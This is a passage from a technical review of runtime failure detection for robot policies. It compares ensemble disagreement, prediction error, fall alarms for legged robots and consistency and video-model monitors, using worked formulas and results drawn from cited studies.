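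Comparing a model's prediction with what happened is a more direct way to detect a dynamics gap, as *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) proposes. Suppose five models all predict that a push will move a block about 10 millimetres, and it moves 4. Their disagreement is close to zero, but the prediction error is about 6 millimetres. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) found that average prediction error revealed most of the changes to its test environments, but some were indistinguishable from noise. Prediction error also doesn't directly measure safety, according to the study, because it doesn't show whether the difference matters for the task.

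Prediction error, like the change in variance, is available only after the robot acts. If a stiff and a soft piece of tissue look identical at rest, neither signal can show beforehand that the first pull will be too strong.

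## Does disagreement warn of falls in walking robots?

Nobody appears to have counted how often ensemble disagreement rose before a legged robot fell, either in simulation or on hardware. Of the few similar studies, some compare disagreement with foothold errors or with the errors of a learned simulator, and others use a related signal to change how the robot walks. The best-measured fall alarm, for a two-legged robot called Digit, was trained on labelled falls and doesn't use disagreement. Its results suggest roughly how fast a disagreement alarm would have to be.

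### How much time is there before a fall?

A robot arm can usually stop and wait for help, but a walking robot has to keep balancing. Suppose its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above its feet. Once it begins to tip like a rigid pole, its tilt grows roughly as follows:

tilt after t seconds ≈ starting tilt × e^(t / 0.30)

The tilt doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so a lean of 2 degrees becomes 16 degrees in about 0.6 seconds.

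*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) measured how much warning an alarm gave before the robot Digit fell. Digit is 1.6 metres tall and weighs 48 kilograms. In a simulator, it stood still while forces pushed it in the back, either suddenly or gradually. On average, the alarm came 0.42 seconds after the push began and 1.17 seconds before the fall, compared with a target of at least 0.2 seconds of warning. A fall counted only once the centre of mass had dropped below a tenth of its starting height, so the robot was already toppling for part of the 1.17 seconds.

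This is too little time for a person to take over. The driving studies allow three seconds, and a driver only has to steer and brake, whereas Digit has 20 powered joints to coordinate. In the studies described here, every handoff goes to another automatic controller.

Many falls also begin with an event that the robot's sensors cannot detect in advance. Just before a push, the robot's inputs are those of normal standing, and a slippery floor can look like a dry one until a foot slides, so nothing in the inputs would make an ensemble disagree. *SafeFall* (2025) identifies six main causes of falls in experiments with humanoid robots, including pushes, slips, sensor drift and control delays, and finds that they usually occur together. Sensor drift builds up gradually and might give an earlier warning, but a warning of a push or a slip can come only once it has begun.

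### An alarm trained on labelled falls

Digit's alarm uses three small networks that take the last quarter of a second of movement as input. One predicts whether the robot will fall, and the other two estimate how much time is left before it does. They were trained on simulated pushes with known outcomes. In 200 simulated tests, there were no false alarms. That result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 1.5%, even if all 200 pushes had been harmless. When the alarm activated the manufacturer's controller, the robot stayed upright in 97% of the runs that would otherwise have ended in a fall.

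The evidence from the real robot is more limited. The researchers pushed it with a pole 13 or 14 times (the paper gives both numbers), and the alarm went off seven times. Each alarm activated the recovery controller, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that performance in simulation carries over to hardware, and they also cite earlier tests on recorded hardware data. But the new trials mainly show that the software runs fast enough.

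The alarm was less reliable for unfamiliar pushes. When the simulated forces hit 16 different places on the body, the false alarm rate rose to 8% on average and 13% for pushes from the side. Training on 400 additional side pushes cut the false alarm rate to 0.3% or less, but the alarm also came about 0.17 seconds later than before.

A disagreement alarm needs no recorded failures, but this advantage matters less for falls than for robot arms, because a simulator can produce falls in large numbers. *SafeFall* used 81,920 simulated runs, each with one to three causes of falling. A disagreement alarm would therefore have to compete with detectors trained on falls, and it may have the best chance of beating them on falls whose causes nobody thought to simulate.

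### Disagreement about where the feet will land

*Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (Singh, Aluckal and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to plan paths for a four-legged Unitree Go1. Three networks predict where the robot's feet will land, based on a scan of the ground ahead and the commanded speed. Each network runs 20 times with dropout switched on, and the variance of all 60 predictions is the uncertainty. The planner penalizes uncertain places so that the robot tends to avoid them.

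The study measures the distance between predicted and actual footholds, the planner's progress and choice of path, and a "feasibility error" based on the robot's stability, but it doesn't count falls.

It also isn't an independent test of disagreement. In an ordinary ensemble, nothing in the training ties the spread to the errors. Here, training fits one to the other. For each batch of examples, it sets a target:

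target uncertainty = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (error − smallest error in batch) / (largest error in batch − smallest error in batch)

If three foothold errors are 10, 15 and 20 centimetres and uncertainty can range from 0 to 1, the uncertainty targets are 0, 0.5 and 1. The training objective also directly rewards a correlation between error and uncertainty, so finding one afterwards mostly confirms that the training worked. A single network with an extra output for its expected error could learn the same thing. Singh and colleagues report that the correlation persists on terrain and at speeds absent from training. That is a fair test of the trained signal, but it doesn't show that disagreement would track errors without being trained to.

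Even the fitted signal was unreliable on the real robot. The researchers flagged the most uncertain stretches of each run and compared foothold errors inside and outside them. In simulation, errors were larger in the flagged stretches in all nine runs, usually by two to four centimetres. On the real robot, they were larger in three of nine runs, equal in two and smaller in four. The researchers based the number of flagged stretches on the number of terrain changes in the test, so there is no false alarm rate either.

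The feasibility error compares the robot's stability at the predicted footholds with its stability at the actual ones. If the robot is equally unstable at both, the error is zero, so a low error doesn't mean the path was safe. The formula also gives a barely stable stance a penalty of almost 100 and a slightly unstable one a penalty of about 1, so tiny differences near the limit of stability can dominate the average. Planning with the uncertainty signal reduced the average error by 37% compared with simply avoiding obstacles. Without one extreme run of the ten, the reduction was 22%.

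### Disagreement in learned simulators

A policy can practise in a learned simulator, a network that predicts the robot's next state. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses disagreement between five predictors to keep the policy from relying on doubtful predictions. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) cuts simulated runs short when the predictors disagree. Both papers use disagreement during training rather than as an alarm while the robot walks.

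Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested the first of these systems on simulated data from the four-legged ANYmal D. Over two seconds of prediction, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes were within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, they are about 17 times as large as the disagreement indicates. A threshold based on recorded disagreement scores could still work, because it depends only on the ranking, but a threshold in physical units such as degrees of tilt would be badly wrong.

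This correlation can't show whether disagreement warns of falls, because the data covers only 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls. Prediction error may also be a poor substitute for falls. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the simulator on new data, and all 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained in 13 of them failed when tested in a separate physics model. That result is about training policies rather than raising alarms, but it is a reason not to assume that a signal that predicts errors also predicts falls.

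### Walking differently when uncertainty rises

Two studies of the four-legged Unitree Go2 come closer to a handoff, though neither uses an ensemble. In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) use a single network with a random input to estimate physical conditions such as friction and load. Eight different random inputs give eight estimates, and their variance determines how far the robot shifts from its normal, adaptive way of walking to a more cautious one:

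weight of the adaptive mode = e^(−β × (variance − threshold))

Below the threshold, the weight is 1. The researchers set β and the threshold so that 10% of ordinary time steps cause some shift and about 1% cause an almost complete one. At 50 time steps a second, an almost complete shift happens every two seconds on average. This rate is tolerable only because a robot can walk cautiously for a moment without much harm.

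With the full system, the robot completed all 15 hardware trials with a heavy load, a slippery surface or a ramp onto foam. It completed 12 with a purely cautious controller and two with a purely adaptive one. But most of the benefit may come from the training rather than the variance. In simulations far from the training conditions, the full system scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 for following speed commands. The same training without the variance-based shift scored 0.55, and the adaptive controller alone scored 0.42. A version that switched between two separate controllers at an uncertainty threshold scored 0.41.

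*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a robot's depth camera fails. Its network estimates the terrain along with its own uncertainty. A gate, trained on labelled examples of corrupted images, then decides whether to ignore the camera and walk blind, using only the sensors in the robot's body and joints. With badly corrupted images, the simulated robot crossed 95 to 100% of the test segments, depending on the terrain. Without the uncertainty estimate and the gate, it crossed 73 to 96%. Training in blind walking mattered more, since without it the robot crossed none.

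The uncertainty also rose mid-jump, even with clean images, because the edges of the gap had left the camera's view. An alarm based on uncertainty alone could therefore interrupt a jump that was going well. Neither study checks whether high uncertainty came before a fall in individual runs.

### Agreeing that the robot will fall

*Learning to Plan Optimistically* (Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020) gave five models five images of a simulated two-legged walker and had them predict the next 15 steps. After 300 rounds of training, the models agreed on how a normal stride would continue. In a falling sequence, they agreed that the walker was about to fall but disagreed about how it would fall. The policy had concentrated on learning to walk, so the models had learned little about the details of falling. The paper shows this in pictures of individual sequences and gives no counts.

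An alarm based on that disagreement would have been correct, but not because the models were unsure whether the walker would fall. Suppose five models predict the height of a robot's body in metres, and anything below 0.6 is a fall:

| Situation | Predicted heights | Standard deviation | Models predicting a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 1.18, 1.19, 1.20, 1.21, 1.22 | 0.014 | 0 of 5 |
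| Unfamiliar jump | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 0.14 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar fall | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.14 | 5 of 5 |
| Familiar fall | 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.014 | 5 of 5 |

The jump and the unfamiliar fall have the same standard deviation, as do normal walking and the familiar fall. Adding falls to the training data would improve the predictions but could also stop the standard deviation from warning of a fall.

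How early disagreement rises depends on what the monitor compares. If it compares predictions several steps ahead, disagreement can rise as soon as a fall appears in the forecast. Disagreement over only the next action or state may stay low until the body is already moving in an unfamiliar way. For a robot like Digit, that delay could take up much of the 1.6 seconds between the push and the fall.

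An alarm can also use what the models predict instead of how much they differ. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), several networks estimate how well a robot could still return to its starting state. The paper proposes three rules for aborting an attempt: when all the estimates are below a limit, when their average is, or when any one of them is. All three rules abort the attempt when every estimate is too low. The third also does so when only one is, so disagreement can still make the robot more cautious.

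## When do failures happen while the ensemble agrees?

An ensemble can fail while its members agree if they all make the same mistake. They may have learned it from the same demonstrations, or they may all lack the same information. They can also agree on a reasonable action that doesn't work, which the robot then repeats until time runs out. In tests on robot arms, many failures occurred without an alarm, but researchers have seldom traced them to a cause. Adding a second monitor can catch more of these failures, but it usually causes more false alarms too.

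### What disagreement proves about error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between an ensemble's disagreement and its errors. If y is the correct action, each member's error has two parts, its distance from the ensemble's mean and the mean's distance from y:

aᵢ − y = (aᵢ − ā) + (ā − y)

Squaring both sides gives:

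(aᵢ − y)² = (aᵢ − ā)² + 2(aᵢ − ā)(ā − y) + (ā − y)²

Averaged over all members, the middle term disappears, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. This leaves:

average squared error of the members = variance + squared error of the mean

Suppose five members output steering values of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, where positive values turn right, but the correct value is −0.10, slightly to the left:

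variance = (0.02² + 0.01² + 0² + 0.01² + 0.02²) / 5 = 0.0002

squared error of the mean = (0.30 + 0.10)² = 0.16

average squared error of the members = (0.38² + 0.39² + 0.40² + 0.41² + 0.42²) / 5 = 0.1602

Nearly all of the error is in the mean, and the variance doesn't measure that error. If the correct value had been 0.30, the mean would be right and the variance would still be 0.0002. A monitor has access to the variance but not to y, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

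High disagreement proves that the members' average error is large. Their average squared error is at least as large as the variance, because the squared error of the mean can't be negative. In the earlier example of a strange road, the variance of 46.4 means that the members' root-mean-square error was at least 6.8 degrees (the square root of 46.4), whatever the correct angle was. But the car steers by the mean, which may still be right. For a given average error of the members, more disagreement makes the mean more accurate. This is why Krogh and Vedelsby, who were looking for accurate predictions rather than alarms, write "We want the networks to disagree!"

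The proof also assumes that only one action is correct. If some members steer −10 degrees around an obstacle and others steer 10 degrees, the formula counts one group as 20 degrees wrong, even when both actions are safe.

A larger ensemble doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each member's error consists of a part that all members share and an independent part with variance σ². For n members, the expected values are:

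disagreement = σ² × (n − 1) / n

squared error of the mean = (shared error)² + σ² / n

Adding members reduces the part of the mean's error that comes from members' individual errors, but the error they share remains and never appears in the disagreement. *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble* cites a 1990 proof that an ensemble's error can fall to zero as it grows if the networks err independently and are right more than half the time. It adds that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. If five networks are each wrong on 10% of inputs and err independently, all five are wrong together on one input in 100,000. If a flaw in their shared training data misleads all five on 1% of inputs, they are all wrong together at least 1,000 times as often.

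Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 points from a square wave and found that disagreement among them followed the error closely, though not perfectly. But they warn that the members of a strongly biased ensemble have all learned similar functions, so they agree even on inputs outside the training set.

### Causes of low-disagreement failures

An ensemble can miss a failure even when its members disagree. Lee and colleagues' ensemble missed failures after training with two experts, probably because its threshold was too high. Grewal and colleagues' ensembles missed some simulated crashes at three seconds but raised an alarm for most of them a second later. The cases below are failures without an alarm, and the members are known to have agreed closely in only some of them.

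If the plate was in the same place in every demonstration, all ensemble members may learn to put the bowl in that place instead of on the plate. Lee and Har recorded such a failure after moving the plate, but their altered copies of the policy disagreed enough to flag it. None of the ensemble studies discussed so far traced a failure to a shared habit and measured low disagreement during it. Few of them examined the causes of individual failures, so this doesn't show that such failures are rare.

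Ensemble members also have no basis for disagreeing about something missing from their input. The closest measured cases involve wrong rather than missing information. Keller and colleagues found that disagreement barely separated normal scenes from those where the robot's reported hand position was off by three centimetres. In the surgical test by Huang and colleagues, the ensemble missed 93 of 100 failures caused by camera or movement faults, which included a frozen camera image. A frozen image can look like familiar input, and the networks then agree on the action that was right when the image froze.

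Small position errors can cause a failure even when the input is familiar. Suppose a post allows an error of 2 millimetres, and five networks would all place the ring about 3 millimetres too far left, within 0.2 millimetres of one another. The variance is tiny, but all five would miss. By Krogh and Vedelsby's argument, networks trained to a low error on the same examples must also disagree little on them, but that low error may still be too large for a task with tight tolerances. The surgical ensemble failed to detect 29 of 30 failures in which the ring or the shunt missed its target.

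An outside disturbance, such as a push, usually comes without warning. Afterwards, the scene may look unfamiliar, or it may look like an ordinary scene with the object in a different place. The surgical ensemble missed about 55 of the 80 failures that followed a disturbance in the scene.

### The slipping charger

The clearest recorded case of a policy getting stuck comes from the plugging task of Lee and colleagues, in which a simulated arm inserts a charger into a socket. They show one run for each of three monitors:

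| Monitor | When it asked for help | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion loss | 9.1 seconds | The charger had begun to slip |
| ThriftyDAgger | 14.7 seconds | The arm had dropped the charger |
| Ensemble variance | Never | The run timed out at 25.0 seconds |

ThriftyDAgger combines ensemble variance with an estimate of the risk of failure. With the ensemble alone, the robot made no progress but raised no alarm. The expert program, which needs about 7.4 seconds for the whole task, took over only because the time limit forced a handoff.

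This happened partly because each network received only the current observation, which did not show that the arm had already spent ten seconds attempting the same movement. If the arm stays in one place, the input stays almost the same, and so do the outputs. A disagreement score that is below the threshold at the start of such a loop will therefore probably stay below it.

These are single runs, and the charger may have slipped differently in each. Lee and colleagues don't show the variance over time, so the members may have disagreed, but below the threshold. The run shows that an ensemble alarm can miss a stuck robot, but not how often.

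### Erratic failures and failures to make progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into two groups and uses a different monitor for each. In an erratic failure, the robot keeps changing its plan, such as switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a failure to make progress, the robot follows a consistent plan that doesn't complete the task. The combined monitor, Sentinel, includes STAC, the consistency check from the earlier comparisons of manipulation monitors.

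The policy plans 16 actions at a time, carries out the first four or eight, and then plans again. The old and new plans therefore overlap. At each step the monitor samples between 32 and 256 plans and compares the two sets over this overlap. One version of the score is:

score = average similarity within the old plans + average similarity within the new plans − 2 × average similarity between old and new plans

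Suppose two plans have a similarity of 1 if they go the same way around an obstacle and 0 otherwise:

| Old plans | New plans | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |
| All left | All left | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

The score doesn't rise when there are two good options, which avoids the main problem with variance. But the last row has the same score whether the left path is clear or blocked. The monitor adds up the scores during a run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that 95% of successful runs stayed below.

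A vision-language model checks whether the robot is making progress. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It answers questions about what has moved, then classifies the run as fine or failing. One model in the study, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because a stuck robot is less urgent than an erratic one.

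The table shows recall, then the false alarm rate, both in percent. In the first three tests, two simulated mobile arms had to close a box or cover an object with a cloth. In the last, a real robot pushed a chair under a table. The first column of results uses the variance of plans from a single policy.

| Test | Plan variance | Consistency | Video | Either consistency or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
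| Box, mostly erratic failures | 26 / 4 | 99 / 6 | 77 / 9 | 100 / 13 |
| Box, mostly lack of progress | 25 / 0 | 65 / 3 | 88 / 11 | 96 / 14 |
| Cloth, mostly lack of progress | 0 / 23 | 12 / 7 | 85 / 7 | 88 / 11 |
| Real chair | 60 / 10 | 80 / 10 | 90 / 0 | 100 / 10 |

In the cloth task, the policy usually let go of the cloth before reaching the object. It did so consistently, so the consistency monitor detected only 12% of the failures and the variance detected none. The members of an ensemble might also agree while making this kind of mistake, but Agia and colleagues trained only one policy per task to save computation.

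Using two monitors mainly helps when the kind of failure is unknown in advance. Averaged over the four tests, Youden's index is 0.58 for the consistency monitor, 0.78 for the video monitor and 0.84 for the combination. But the combination beat the better of the two monitors in only one test, tied with it in the real chair test and did slightly worse in the other two. The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes.

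The video monitor's scores probably overstate its performance, because the table uses the better model for each task, apparently chosen from results on the same runs. With the same prompt, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 95% of successful runs in the cloth task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 16%. In the first box test, GPT-4o flagged 9% and Claude flagged 65%. For the cloth task, the table also uses a majority vote over three prompts.

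The video alarms also came late. In the two tests where the failure was a lack of progress, the average alarm under changed conditions came 22 seconds into a 24-second run for the box and 12 seconds into a 13-second run for the cloth. A timer set to those moments would have caught every failure, and its only false alarms would have been on successful runs that took that long. Agia and colleagues did not compare their monitor with such a timer.

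### What later tests found

Later studies got weaker results from the consistency monitor. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which introduced FIPER, used Agia and colleagues' recordings for two of its five tasks. The monitor's balanced accuracy was 88% on the chair task, about the same as before, but 71% on the task of pushing a T-shaped block, compared with the more than 90% that Agia and colleagues had reported.

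Part of the difference may come from adding up scores over the whole run. FIPER found that these totals work much better on tasks where failed runs last longer than successful ones, and concluded that they detect failures mainly through run length. Its tests gave the monitor only the scores from a recent window, which removes much of this advantage. FIPER also averaged the monitor's results over several thresholds, so run length may not explain the whole drop.

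Their illustrations also show that the score can rise when nothing is wrong, as in the second row of the worked example. When a policy has two good options and settles on one, the set of plans changes, which raises the score. This can cause false alarms in tasks with many valid actions.

The results were even worse with large pretrained policies. In tests by Römer and colleagues, the consistency monitor caught 65% of failures on LIBERO-Plus but only 4% on the real arm. Neither later study tested the full method proposed by Agia and colleagues, because both left out the video monitor.

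A consistency monitor also needs time to work, because at the first step it has no earlier plan to compare with. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compared it with a signal that measures how much the policy's plans change when the instruction is reworded. The rewording signal was available immediately but weak, with an AUROC of about 0.60. Consistency overtook it by about the twelfth step, where the best signals reached 0.70 to 0.79. By then, many runs had finished, and the rest included an unusually large share of slow successes. The study covers one trained policy and one kind of changed condition.

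### Is disagreement only meant for unfamiliar inputs?

Ensemble disagreement estimates a lack of knowledge, so one can argue that it isn't meant to detect failures on familiar inputs. On this view, an ensemble that misses such a failure has not malfunctioned, and a second monitor is needed to catch it.

Some evidence suggests that failures are harder to detect when conditions match those in training. Römer and colleagues' alarm had a balanced accuracy of 64% when a policy pushed a T-shaped block under its training conditions, compared with 79% and 73% in two tests with changed scenes. Those two tests also used a different policy and different tasks, which could explain some of the gap, but Keller and colleagues found a similar gap when they used the same kind of policy in standard and altered scenes. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that some situations may "look simple" but be hard for the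 policy, for example because of complex contact between objects.

However, this argument doesn't explain every miss. The expert that demonstrated the plugging task succeeded 98% of the time, so the training data should contain few slipping chargers. If the slip was unfamiliar, the ensemble should have detected it even under the narrower definition. The diffusion-loss monitor reacted to a slip in its own run, which suggests the policy's input contained some sign of it. The ensemble also missed many of the deliberate camera faults and disturbances in the surgical test.

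When the ensemble raises no alarm, an operator can therefore conclude at most that the scene resembles the networks' training data, and the controller can still fail in such a scene. Even if the ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly, a handoff system that has to catch these failures needs another source of information.

### Choosing a second monitor

A second monitor can catch failures that the ensemble missed only if it can raise an alarm by itself. Some combinations suppress alarms instead. FIPER, for example, raises an alarm only when both of its signals cross their thresholds. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) first flags anything unusual, then uses a vision-language model to discard harmless deviations. Such a filter can reduce false alarms, but it never examines a failure that the first stage classified as normal.

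Letting either monitor raise the alarm catches more failures but also flags more successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* measured this with FIPER's two signals, each with a constant threshold. Requiring both signals to cross their thresholds caught 59% of failures and flagged 13% of successful runs. Accepting either one caught 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successful runs. The monitors of Agia and colleagues were easier to combine because each had a low false alarm rate on its own. Even so, at the combined rates from the first box test, only about one alarm in 130 would be correct if one run in a thousand failed.

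The two monitors also have to miss different failures. In the second box test, the consistency monitor missed 35% of failures and the video monitor missed 12%. If these misses were independent, about 4% of failures (0.35 × 0.12) would escape both monitors, which is what Agia and colleagues observed. The same calculation gives 13% for the cloth task, where the observed figure was 12%. Two monitors that depend on the same obscured camera could do much worse.

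ThriftyDAgger adds a second signal to an ensemble. Lee and colleagues tested it on the same tasks as the plain ensemble. Each cell gives recall, then the false alarm rate, in percent.

| Task | Variance alone | Variance and estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 81 / 69 | 95 / 79 |
| Pushing, one expert | 100 / 89 | 100 / 98 |
| Pushing, two experts | 29 / 10 | 58 / 34 |
| Plugging | 22 / 73 | 26 / 69 |

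Adding the risk estimate doubled recall in the task with two experts but more than tripled the false alarm rate. Youden's index changed by less than 0.10 in every task, which is within the margin of error for 100 runs. The plugging figures with the risk estimate have the same kind of inconsistency as the plain ensemble's.

A risk estimate learned from the robot's own runs may have some of the same gaps as the ensemble. *RAFAIL* (2026) instead monitors the relationships between objects that matter for the task and estimates how far the task has progressed. It argues that signals of deviation or uncertainty can miss a small but consequential error in how objects interact. For example, a monitor that checks whether the ring is over the post could detect a miss even when the ensemble's five networks agree. *RAFAIL* learns which relationships matter from a vision-language model during training,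 so it doesn't have to wait for that model's output while the robot is moving.

The second monitor may also be good enough to make the ensemble unnecessary. The detection rates for each type of failure in the surgical test imply that an alarm from either the ensemble or logpZO would have caught between 67% and 84% of all failures, depending on how often they caught the same failures. The world model caught 96% on its own. Adding the ensemble to it could have caught at most the remaining 4%, and might have raised the number of false alarms from two to four.
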